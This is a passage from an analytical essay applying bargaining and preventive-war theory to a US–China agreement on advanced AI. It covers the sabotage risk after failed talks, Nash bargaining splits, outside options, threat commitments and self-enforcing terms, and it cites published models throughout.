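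Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly. Until then, they expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government might therefore ignore the danger for years and then panic within weeks, with little time to check its information.

### Could an attack stop the project?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no country can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary because there are many other ways to disrupt a project.

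Mazarr replies that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He has an entire industry in mind, while Hendrycks and colleagues are considering a concentrated effort like the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024, which would put the best researchers and chips in one place. Mueller agrees with Mazarr about the United States, because the size and variety of its AI industry make it difficult to attack effectively. He describes China's industry as more centrally controlled, so the two countries may not be equally vulnerable. A national project would make the United States easier to sabotage than it is now, so anyone estimating the risk of attack should consider whether failed talks would lead Washington to set one up.

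Even a successful attack might only delay AI development. The researchers would keep their knowledge if their data centre were destroyed, and they could start again elsewhere.

Even if both countries are vulnerable today, they may not stay so. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to refrain from fortifying its data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite, that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if frontier projects became hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, which they consider dangerously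 unstable. As Mueller points out, a country can't both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure its rival by staying exposed. To stay exposed, the United States would also have to persuade several private companies to do the same.

The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is behind in AI, because the leader loses more if each side wrecks the other's projects. Mueller compares this to a chess player gladly trading a rook for a queen. To deter China, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to Chinese AI, and such threats are less credible. It would also have to know who attacked it, which may be unclear after a covert operation. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide probably do less damage, so failing to deter them may matter less.

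### Would the advantage justify the risk?

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage when they argue that a nuclear-armed rival would attack. Fearon rejects that assumption in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon its enemy could use or a nearly perfect defence. Both depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together beforehand, and the enemy can respond with decoys, more weapons or other means of delivery.

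North Korea illustrates Fearon's point. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Wealth from AGI would therefore give a country little extra power to conquer or coerce a nuclear rival. In Powell's terms, the declining country's chances of survival hardly fall, so a preventive attack has no purpose. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize marginal territory, and that an arms race to restore secure nuclear forces would bring its own dangers.

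Fearon also objects that the opposing view would make racing for AGI irrational too. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody could trust even their own government with it, so the only rational policy would be to destroy all the work everywhere at once.

Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded that the danger of a superintelligence disarming a nuclear state is remote. Something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and they suspect that humans judging this danger are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But they doubt that a rival would go to war over it. Attacks might not eliminate the programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) and a RAND working paper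 by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in support. However, they acknowledge that the United States did risk nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, he may be wrong about the risk, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller stresses this point, and it seems to be the main lesson of RAND's work on preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others, and set out the variables that create the pressure. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It also warned that experts may make war more likely by telling governments how much AI could change the world. Mueller therefore advises a country in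 the lead not to oversell what AGI will do for its military. He admits that Washington has little control over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

### Putting the three together

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the three conditions combine. As in the earlier table, a country expects a payoff of 58 if the balance of power holds and 26 if its rival pulls ahead and the country's later chance of winning falls to 20 percent. Its only option is sabotage, which does not itself lower this payoff but might escalate into a nuclear war that the government values at −200. The last column gives the highest chance of nuclear war at which sabotage is still worthwhile.

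| Chance that the rival is really pulling ahead | Chance that sabotage would stop it | Later chance of winning if it does pull ahead | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.3% |

Each critic of the sabotage proposal may be only partly right, but their doubts multiply and can together defeat the case for attacking. A government that is unsure whether the threat is real, whether sabotage would work and how much it stands to lose would accept almost no risk of nuclear war. If it valued nuclear war at −2,000, the risk it would accept would fall below 1 percent even in the first row. A deliberate attack on a major American or Chinese project therefore looks unlikely while AI progress remains gradual and hard to judge. It would become much more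 likely if one country announced a bid for dominance, concentrated its effort in one place and seemed close to success.

War might also start over something other than an AI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. They also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide. Both sides would also have more reason to fear a first strike, which would make them quicker to shoot. An estimate of the risk of war after failed talks will therefore be too low if it counts only planned attacks on AI projects.

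### When an expected attack helps an agreement

An agreement can remove the reason for a preventive attack by stopping the shift in power. In the worked example, a pause that kept the declining country's chance of winning at 60 percent would make peace worth 58 to it, more than the 50 it expects from war. The declining country would not have to trust a promise to share the benefits later, because it would keep the strength to claim its share. But if its chance of winning fell by more than 10 percentage points during the pause, it would again do better to attack, so a badly designed pause could lead to war even if both sides kept to the rules.

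Whether the rising country will pause depends on whether it expects an attack. It gets 42 from the pause, 30 from a war, and at least 74 from a race without a war, so it should refuse the pause unless it thinks an attack is at least 73 percent likely. On the best terms the declining country would accept, the rising country gets 50 from the pause and needs to think an attack is only 55 percent likely. The threat of attack therefore affects how the gains are divided as well as whether the rising country signs. If Mazarr is right that nobody believes the threat, the rising country will keep racing. The outcome is worse if the threat is real and the rising country doesn't believe it, because the talks fail and then the attack comes.

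A credible threat can also do harm if the country it targets expects to suffer whether or not it complies. Brundage distinguishes threatening force against a country that breaks well-defined safety rules from striking out of fear when no rules exist. Under the first kind of threat, a country can stay safe by complying. If a government thought its rival would sabotage its data centres even during a pause, it would gain nothing by complying and would have good reason to hide and fortify them. That would make the agreement harder to verify and the next attack harder to limit.

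Secrecy makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because it leaves few traces and so causes little diplomatic damage. But under an agreement, the lack of traces makes sabotage hard to tell from an accident. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and a government that blames its rival for an accident may abandon a deal that both sides were keeping. Openness is risky too, since Mueller warns that the transparency that calms a rival's suspicions also tends to improve the rival's ability to attack.

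A country that expects to lose its chance to attack within a year can't wait through two years of negotiation without losing that option, so its rival has a strong incentive to prolong the talks. Unless both sides freeze their most advanced projects while they negotiate, the talks may lead the first country to attack sooner.

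## Find the terms both countries would accept

Once a government has estimated the race and the attacks that might follow failed talks, it can put a value on that outcome, and it shouldn't sign a deal worth less to it. Suppose a deal would be worth 100 to the two countries together. Without a deal, the leader in the race expects 50 and the follower expects 20. Both gain from any deal that gives the leader between 50 and 80 and the follower the rest. A real treaty would divide the value through terms such as how much computing power each side may use and who gets access to the best systems.

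These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section unless they come from a named model. If the two fallbacks added up to more than 100, no terms would suit both countries. Two over-optimistic governments can end up in that position before a race, as they can before a war.

### Where in the range a deal would fall

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed what is still the leading answer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field, describe it as the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the leader gets x, the product here is

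(x − 50) × (100 − x − 20).

The product of the two countries' gains is largest when the leader's share is x = 65. Each country then gains 15 over its fallback, and the product is 225. At 70 to 30 or 60 to 40, the product is 200. If the countries can pass value to each other one for one, the leader's share is 50 plus half the amount by which its fallback exceeds the other country's.

Now suppose both sides believe that the follower would sabotage the leader's data centres if the talks failed, and that this would cut the leader's fallback to 25 and the follower's to 15. The range of acceptable shares for the leader widens from 50–80 to 25–85. The difference between the fallbacks shrinks from 30 to 10, so the split becomes 55 to 45. The leader's share is 10 lower than before, even though no attack takes place.

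The split depends only on the difference between the two countries' fallbacks, so a danger that hurts both equally makes a deal more attractive without favouring either. If a higher risk of losing control of AI lowered each fallback by 10, the split would stay at 65 to 35.

Nash's rule also gives a different concession from the smallest one a country would accept. In the seven-month example from Roussel and colleagues' model, a concession of 0.015 was enough for China to agree to pause. But if value can pass freely between the two countries, Nash's rule gives China half of the total gain from the pause, which takes a concession of about 0.14. An American negotiator who offers only 0.015 should therefore expect a long negotiation.

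Nash derived his solution from conditions that he thought any reasonable agreement should meet. A more realistic argument for it comes from models in which the two sides take turns making offers. If each refusal carried a 10 percent chance that the talks collapse, the leader would propose a split of 65.8 to 34.2 and the follower 64.2 to 35.8. Each would accept the other's proposal because refusing would bring no more on average. As the chance of collapse shrinks towards zero, both proposals approach 65 to 35.

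Patience also matters if delay pushes the countries to agree. If the leader's government faces an election and discounts the future twice as heavily as the follower, the leader gets only a third of the surplus of 30, and the split becomes 60 to 40.

### Which fallback counts

Talks can fail in several ways, and a country may value each outcome differently. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the result of bargaining by alternating offers approaches Nash's solution, provided the fallbacks in the formula match the pressure to agree. If the pressure comes from delay, the fallbacks are what each side gets while the talks continue. If it comes from the risk that an outside event ends the talks, the fallbacks are what each side gets after that event.

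An option that a country can take only by walking out works differently. Suppose the leader could leave and form a pact with its allies worth 55 to it. The follower is already offering 65, so the threat to leave is not credible and the split stays at 65 to 35. If the pact were worth 70, the follower would have to match it, making the split 70 to 30. An analyst who used 70 as the leader's fallback in Nash's formula would wrongly predict 75 to 25.

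Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested these two predictions in laboratory bargaining. The prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would take it performed well compared with the usual practice of entering the option in the formula. Ray and Vohra (2024) reach a similar theoretical conclusion for groups, where a threat to form a smaller coalition limits the possible deals but doesn't count as a fallback.

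The principle depends on the other side getting a last chance to improve its offer before anyone leaves, so governments can't assume that it always holds. The 1989 survey describes a variant in which a bargainer can quit as soon as its own offer is refused, as a caller can by hanging up the telephone. In that variant, the other side may or may not believe an ultimatum. A leader who announces on television that an offer is final may be closer to the caller's position.

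In AI talks, it therefore matters when each country would race, restrict exports or sabotage. The table starts from fallbacks of 50 and 20 and assumes that export controls would take 10 from the follower and 4 from the leader.

| Action | When it happens | Split (leader to follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Throughout the talks | 65 to 35 |
| Export controls | Already in force during the talks | 68 to 32 |
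| New export controls | Only if the leader walks out | 65 to 35, because walking out is worth 46 to the leader |
| Sabotage | Only if the follower walks out | 65 to 35, because walking out is worth 15 to the follower |
| Sabotage | After any collapse, including one that nobody chose | 55 to 45 if the risk of collapse is what drives the talks |

The follower gains little by threatening to walk out and attack. It gains more if the leader fears that an election, a crisis over Taiwan or a leaked intelligence report could end the talks and lead to sabotage. Each time either country refuses an offer, the leader then risks losing 25 and the follower risks losing 5.

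If both countries froze their frontier projects during the talks, either could race only by leaving. Suppose endless frozen talks would be worth 30 to each country. The split would then be 50 to 50. Leaving to race is also worth 50 to the leader, so it wouldn't gain by leaving. The freeze alone would therefore lower the leader's share by 15. In practice the loss would be smaller, because frozen talks can still collapse into a race. If the risk of collapse and the delay mattered equally to both countries, the fallbacks would lie halfway between 30–30 and 50–20, and the split would be 57.5 to 42.5. A leader that opposes a freeze may be protecting its bargaining position and still want a treaty.

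### Would the leader sign?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine an agreement that would rely on a proposed device inside AI chips to check or enforce agreed limits. In their appendix they ask whether a country that is well ahead would join. They set the value of an equal agreement at 1 for each side. Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. A country that stays out expects

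value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, so a country should refuse an equal agreement if it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. They add that a country with an 80 percent chance might still join, given plausible values. Those values have to be slightly more favourable to an agreement than in their example, where racing would be worth 1.08 to that country and an equal agreement would be worth 1. It would join on equal terms if the chance of catastrophe were above 17 percent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

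Otherwise, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the follower can offer concessions. The table applies their formula to a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, assuming the leader receives everything the follower gives up.

| Value of winning | Leader's fallback | Follower's fallback | Concession the leader needs | Most the follower would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
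| 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.23 | none | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 0.46 |

In the second row, the follower can easily compensate the leader for signing. Under Nash's rule it would transfer about 0.4, much more than the 0.08 needed. In the last row, no terms would be acceptable to both countries.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise value for winning. A state that only wanted to keep what it has would value winning at close to 1, and one that wanted as much territory and wealth as possible might value it at 2 to 10. High values make a deal harder to reach because they mean that some of the gains belong to third countries, so neither side can offer them as compensation, or that the winner enjoys dominance for its own sake. If two countries already shared everything equally, winning could be worth no more than 2 to a government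 that cared only about its share, and the fallbacks would add up to less than the deal whenever racing carried any risk of catastrophe.

Assuming that defeat is as bad as extinction makes agreement look easier than it is. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 in the second row, the fallbacks would rise to 1.13 and 0.49. Agreement would still be possible, but the surplus would fall from 0.65 to 0.38.

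In this model the leader needs compensation to sign, whereas in the Roussel example China needed it. Aarne and Petrie's treaty makes the countries equal, so the leader gives up its lead by signing. Roussel's pause keeps the leader in front and only makes the contest safer. Capping both countries' computing power at the same level would be closer to the treaty, and capping it in proportion to what each already has would be closer to the pause. Negotiators could therefore shift the benefits of an agreement from one country to the other by changing the caps, without paying anyone.

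### Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

A leader can also offer the follower money or technology to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, explains why the leader might offer technology when money wouldn't work. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the model, research produces discoveries at random. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, and one of them will be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both countries. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. It keeps the transformative discovery. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both return to racing permanently.

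The leader is then sure to finish first. The follower gets free access to a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested. Accidents become rarer because only one country is experimenting.

Cash often can't replace sharing technology. If the leader pays the follower to stop racing, the gap between them widens until the follower is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and would resume racing before the gap grew that large. The leader expects that in turn, so the deal never starts. A single payment up front fails too, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. In some cases only cash works, mostly where discoveries are slow and the payments would last a long time. Technology works better where discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

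The bargain depends on how far apart the countries are. With one set of inputs in *The IAEA Solution*, a gap of two discoveries works. At a gap of one the follower would rather race, because it might well overtake the leader, and at three or more the leader would rather stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when four conditions hold together:

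- Discoveries come often enough.
- Ordinary AI progress is valuable, but not too valuable. If it is worth little, a distant follower drops out without any deal, and if it is worth too much, both sides want to race whatever the gap.
- Any single discovery is unlikely to be the transformative one.
- The stakes of winning or losing the race are high.

The last condition is surprising. High stakes make the leader fear defeat, so it will still share at gaps wide enough for the follower to accept. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing from 4 to 1 in the example, the bargain no longer worked at any gap because the leader had too little to fear.

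In one version, the follower can also research in secret. The bargain still holds in some cases, because secret research costs money and an accident would reveal it. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader discovers and expects one piece of technology at fixed intervals. That also works for some inputs, although the follower couldn't tell an unlucky leader with nothing left to share from one that was cheating.

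Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, some of which were close to being able to build one, objected that they were getting nothing in return. The superpowers then added a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager accept that the record is mixed, since some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons.

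The comparison is weakest on the follower's largest concession. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons in 1968, and other countries could tolerate that. An AI follower would have to help its rival reach a decisive advantage that nobody has yet, in return for benefits that the winner could later cut off. In the model, the game ends when transformative AI arrives. The loser takes a fixed loss and can't attack beforehand. A follower that expected real subjugation would probably want a say in how the leader builds and uses the final system, and that control is much harder to share than old discoveries.

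### Improving a fallback before the talks

If the split depends on the difference between fallbacks, each country can gain by shifting that difference in its favour before it negotiates. Suppose either country could spend 3 on new data centres that raised its own fallback by 5 and lowered its rival's by 5. Its share of the deal would rise by 5, for a net gain of 2. But if the rival does the same, the two build-ups cancel out, the split returns to 65 to 35, and each country is 3 poorer.

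Outsiders and the other government will find it hard to tell a chip build-up meant to gain leverage in talks from ordinary racing. The build-up could convince the rival that the talks are a cover, and it leaves more chips in place if an agreement later collapses.

Having better alternatives can hurt a negotiator. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, describes a seller who gains the option of selling elsewhere. Without that option, a buyer who valued the good less could show it by answering slowly. If the seller might leave, slow answers no longer work as a signal, eager buyers also have reason to hold back, and the seller ends up worse off. A government with an attractive alternative to an agreement might likewise learn less from its rival's hesitation. The parallel is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that every new option strengthens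 a negotiator.

### Choosing threats in advance

A country can also try to change what it would do if talks fail. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover this. In his model, each side first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two sides then bargain with those threats as the fallback. The table uses the earlier numbers for export controls and sabotage, and adds a case with both.

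| | Follower would race | Follower would sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Leader would race | Fallbacks 50 and 20, split 65 to 35 | Fallbacks 25 and 15, split 55 to 45 |
| Leader would race and cut off chips | Fallbacks 46 and 10, split 68 to 32 | Fallbacks 22 and 6, split 58 to 42 |

Whatever the follower threatens, the leader does better by threatening to cut off chips, and the follower does better by threatening sabotage. They end up with a 58 to 42 split. If the talks succeed, the threats don't reduce the combined total. If the talks fail, the countries get 28 between them instead of 70.

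This holds only if each side is bound to its threat. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, objects that committing is voluntary. In the table, a follower free to choose after the talks failed would race, because sabotage leaves it worse off by 4 or 5. The leader would prefer to keep selling chips. Unless something binds them, or a government would attack for the reasons that lead states to preventive war, both threats are bluffs and the split goes back to 65 to 35. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly. The United States and China are closer to that situation, although their dealings may not continue for long if one of them could gain a decisive advantage.

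A threat affects the terms even if it is only half believed. If both countries think there is a 50 percent chance that sabotage would follow failed talks, the leader gets 60 and the follower gets 40. The danger is that the two countries believe different things. A leader that sees no chance of sabotage will expect 65 for itself, while a follower that is sure it would attack will expect 45 for itself. Together they expect 10 more than there is to divide, even though both would prefer any split that gives the leader between 50 and 85 to failure.

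### When commitments collide

Governments can bind themselves to demands as well as threats. In *Commitment Tactics*, Muthoo (2009) discusses commitments that bargainers can revoke only by harming their own position, and cites Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation. A president who promises voters that the country will keep its lead in AI does the same. Backing down would be embarrassing, so the other side has to take the demand seriously.

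Suppose each country can either stay flexible or commit to 10 more than its share under Nash's rule, so that the leader demands 75 or the follower demands 45. If only one commits, the flexible side takes what is left. If both commit, their demands total 120, more than the 100 available, and the talks fail. Committing gains a country 10 against a flexible rival and loses it 5 against a committed one, so each should commit unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If each commits two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by committing more or less often, and the talks fail 44 percent of the time.

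With the sabotage fallbacks of 25 and 15, a collision leaves each country 20 worse off than giving way would. Each then commits only one time in three, and the talks fail 11 percent of the time. A worse no-deal outcome makes governments more careful about committing, as long as they know the other side may be committing too.

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. It models this problem with two AI agents instead of two states. The agents tell each other what they demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. Bargaining ends when their demands are compatible, or when they lock in incompatible demands and each carries out its announced response. Before bargaining starts, each agent can bind itself to a way of bargaining, such as refusing to accept less than half,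 or demanding everything from an opponent that it can prove will give in.

The agents can also choose what to learn. An agent that isn't ready to commit may stop listening, because a rival has no reason to make an aggressive commitment that the agent will never hear about. DiGiovanni notes that the rival might do the same. Each could then commit without knowing what the other had done, and their demands could be incompatible even though both acted sensibly. Unlike most of the bargaining theory above, the model doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly. It does assume that every commitment is fully believable, so it fits governments less well than the machines it describes.

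Commitments can also clash because the two sides disagree about what is fair. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges points out that a bargainer may commit to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. He cites experiments in which one person proposes how to share some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western university students offered between 42 and 48 percent on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. In the AI example, the follower might consider an equal split fair, while the leader might want shares in proportion to the fallbacks, which would be about 71 to 29. Both positions are reasonable, but the two demands add up to about 121 percent of the total.

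Torges thinks collisions are more likely in a close race, because each side must choose before seeing the other's choice. When one side is clearly ahead, the other can adapt. This is a problem for a treaty between near-equals, even though they have the most to gain from avoiding a race.

A government could protect itself by attaching a condition to its commitment. The leader might promise to insist on 75 unless the follower had made an equally firm promise, in which case it would accept 65 to 35. If the follower made the matching promise, they would settle at 65 to 35 and neither would lose anything. But a follower who thinks 50 to 50 is fair would write that into its condition, and the talks would fail anyway. So the two governments would have to agree on the compromise before either made a public demand.

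## Test whether each country would keep to the terms

A 65 to 35 split may suit both governments when they sign but fail two years later, because by then the leader may have more chips, a better fallback or a secret project close to success. Under limited commitment, where governments can't bind themselves to comply in future, the terms have to meet the compliance condition at every date. This rules out some terms that both sides would sign. The numbers are again invented unless they come from a named model.

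### How patient a country must be

Suppose the two countries face the same choice every year. Each gets C in a year when both comply. A country that breaks out while the other complies gets T that year. The other country then discovers the breakout and restarts, and each gets R in every later year. Whether a country breaks out depends on its patience, δ, which measures how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now.

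Complying forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Breaking out is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, a country needs a patience of at least 0.5 to keep to the terms. If the race is worse, with R = −1, the minimum falls to 0.33, as long as the wronged country would still rather race than hold back alone. In a trust dilemma, T is smaller than C, so even a very impatient country complies if it expects the other to.

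Most governments would seem to pass this test easily if they expected the agreement to last. If a country's patience is 0.9 a year and R is 1, it gains from a breakout only if its rival takes more than six and a half years to respond. But a country has less reason to keep to an agreement that may end anyway. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance each year that an election or a crisis over Taiwan will end the agreement and restart the race, whatever the country does. Its effective patience is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and it gains from cheating if its rival needs more than about 13 months to respond.

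A fixed end date can also undermine the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a country for cheating on the last day, so both would cheat then. A country that expects this loses nothing by cheating the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan analyses, has the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Its threats against cheating therefore need to involve what happens after 2040, such as the terms on which each side restarts.

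Passing the patience test makes compliance possible but not certain, because each country still has to expect the other to comply.

### When one breakout settles everything

The formula assumes that the wronged country can always punish the cheat later. A breakout that brings a decisive advantage removes that possibility.

Suppose a breakout is decisive with probability q. If it is, the winner keeps getting 5 in every later year. If it isn't, the race follows as before. With the earlier numbers, the country complies only if δ(1 − q) is at least 0.5, or at least 0.33 when R = −1.

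| Chance that a breakout is decisive | Patience needed if racing is worth 1 | Patience needed if racing is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 50% | no patience is enough | 0.67 |
| 60% | no patience is enough | 0.83 |
| 67% or more | no patience is enough | no patience is enough |

Patience can even work against the agreement here, because a patient country cares more about both a future spent racing and a future in which it dominates. Gan relates the temptation to seek dominance to a finding by the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas that rivals may fight because an advantage won today also helps them later.

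An agreement can lower q by giving the other side time to respond before a cheating country's lead becomes permanent. Aarne and Petrie point out that if each country could check compliance almost in real time, a cheating country would have to complete the decisive step extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. A leader who thinks his country is one training run away from dominance would still see little reason to comply.

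### Move the terms as the fallbacks move

A country may also leave openly because its alternatives have improved. Suppose an agreement gives a leader and a follower 100 to divide in each of two periods. The leader's fallback is 30 in the first period and 70 in the second, perhaps because it will have built more data centres by then. The follower's is 20 in both.

Without a deal, the leader could get 100 over the two periods and the follower 40. Nash's rule gives each country half of the 60 that a deal would add, so the leader would get 130 in total, or 65 a period. That bargain fails in the second period, when the leader can get 70 by leaving instead of 65 by staying.

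| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's fallback | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Follower's fallback | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Even terms (leader to follower) | 65 to 35 | 65 to 35, and the leader leaves | 130 to 70 if kept |
| Shifting terms (leader to follower) | 60 to 40 | 70 to 30, and both stay | 130 to 70 |

The shifting terms give each country the same total as the even terms, and neither can gain by leaving at either date. The follower takes a larger share at first because the leader will be able to demand more later. If the follower signed the even terms, it would have to raise its offer to 70 in the second period to keep the leader from leaving, and the leader would collect 135 in total.

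The follower should ask for still more at the start if it expects the leader to reopen the whole bargain in the second period. Nash's rule would give the leader 75 in that period, which is its fallback of 70 plus half of the surplus of 10. To keep the leader's total at 130, the first-period split would have to be 55 for the leader and 45 for the follower. So the follower needs to know whether the leader will ask for just enough to stay or for as much as it can get.

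Economists first worked out contracts of this kind for employment. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies a firm and a worker who can each walk away at any time and trade labour at a market wage that changes at random. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both sides stay. The best contract changes the wage only when it falls outside the current range, and then only by enough to bring it back in.

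An AI agreement could follow the same rule. Suppose the terms start at 50 to 50. If the leader pulls away and the fallbacks become 70 and 20, both sides will accept only a leader's share between 70 and 80, so the rule raises it to 70. If the follower overtakes the leader and the fallbacks become 20 and 70, the leader's share falls to 30. If the leader does pull away but its fallback later drops from 70 to 40, any share between 40 and 80 would satisfy both sides, so the leader keeps its 70. The terms follow the balance of power, but they lag behind it and depend on what happened earlier.

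A patient country will sometimes stay in an agreement even when it would gain more this year by leaving. Suppose a leader gets 65 a year on even terms. If its fallback jumps to 70 for one year and then returns to 30, it gains 5 by leaving and then loses 35 a year, so it stays unless its patience is below 0.125. If the fallback stays at 70, the leader will leave these terms however patient it is. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds a related pattern among people who insure each other against bad luck without a contract. They end up sharing all their risks in the long run if they are patient enough, but otherwise some risk always stays unshared.

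The idea has some support outside theory. Households in a village could protect each other from bad harvests by sharing risk, but studies find that each household's consumption still rises and falls with its own income. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, try to explain this by assuming that a household with a good harvest can stop helping the others. The comparison with countries developing frontier AI is limited, because villagers expect to remain neighbours for decades and one good harvest can't give a household control over the rest.

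In practice, a negotiator has to judge whether a change in fallbacks will last. A six-month lead that the follower is sure to close doesn't require new terms, but a growing stock of chips probably does.

### When no terms can hold

Changing the terms between periods made the two-period deal work because the second-period fallbacks added up to 90, less than the 100 available. If the leader's second-period fallback were 85 instead of 70, the fallbacks would add up to 105, and no first-period arrangement could keep both countries in the deal.

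As in a single negotiation, no terms can hold if what the two countries could each take by leaving adds up to more than the deal has to divide. But here they may leave at different times. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, adds what one country could secure by acting today to what the other could expect to secure by acting in the next period, discounted for the delay. If the total is larger than everything there is to share from today on, the countries can't avoid a costly conflict. The second country will never accept less in the next period than it could seize then, and what remains is too little to keep the first country from acting now.

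The earlier example of a preventive war fails this test. The declining country expects 50 from attacking today. If it waits until its chance of winning falls to 20 percent, its rival could fight for the remaining 80 with an 80 percent chance of winning, and expect 64 − 10 = 54. A deal would have to give them at least 104 in total for both to keep to it, but only 100 is available.

Powell gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply to a draft agreement. A deal must fail if the amount one side could get by fighting grows by more than war would destroy. The rival could get 30 by fighting today and 54 by fighting in the next period. That gain of 24 is more than the 20 that war would destroy, so the deal fails.

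The sum test only identifies agreements that would fail however they were drafted, so passing it doesn't show that a deal will work. If the declining country's chance of winning fell to 40 percent instead of 20, the deal would pass with a sum of 50 + 38 = 88, but it would still fail if the rival later bargained as hard as it could.

An agreement can fail the test even when the two sides are equal, if breaking out first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose the total at stake is 100 and whichever country broke out first would have a 60 percent chance of taking all of it. Each country would expect 60 from moving first, but no division of 100 gives 60 to both. A larger share for one side gives the other more reason to cheat. The agreement therefore has to reduce the advantage of moving first, which depends on inspection and response times.

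The patience formula doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that countries face the same choice every year. Powell proves that the sum test never fails under those conditions. Cooperation between patient rivals depends on conditions staying the same, and they don't when power shifts greatly and rapidly.

Nobody knows whether AI would shift power so fast. Powell suspected that ordinary differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, although he found it hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. He thought the best evidence came from domestic politics, where a weak party that happens to win an election knows it will soon lose power and spends heavily to protect its policies while it can. A government that expected to lose its lead in AI might behave similarly.

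### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

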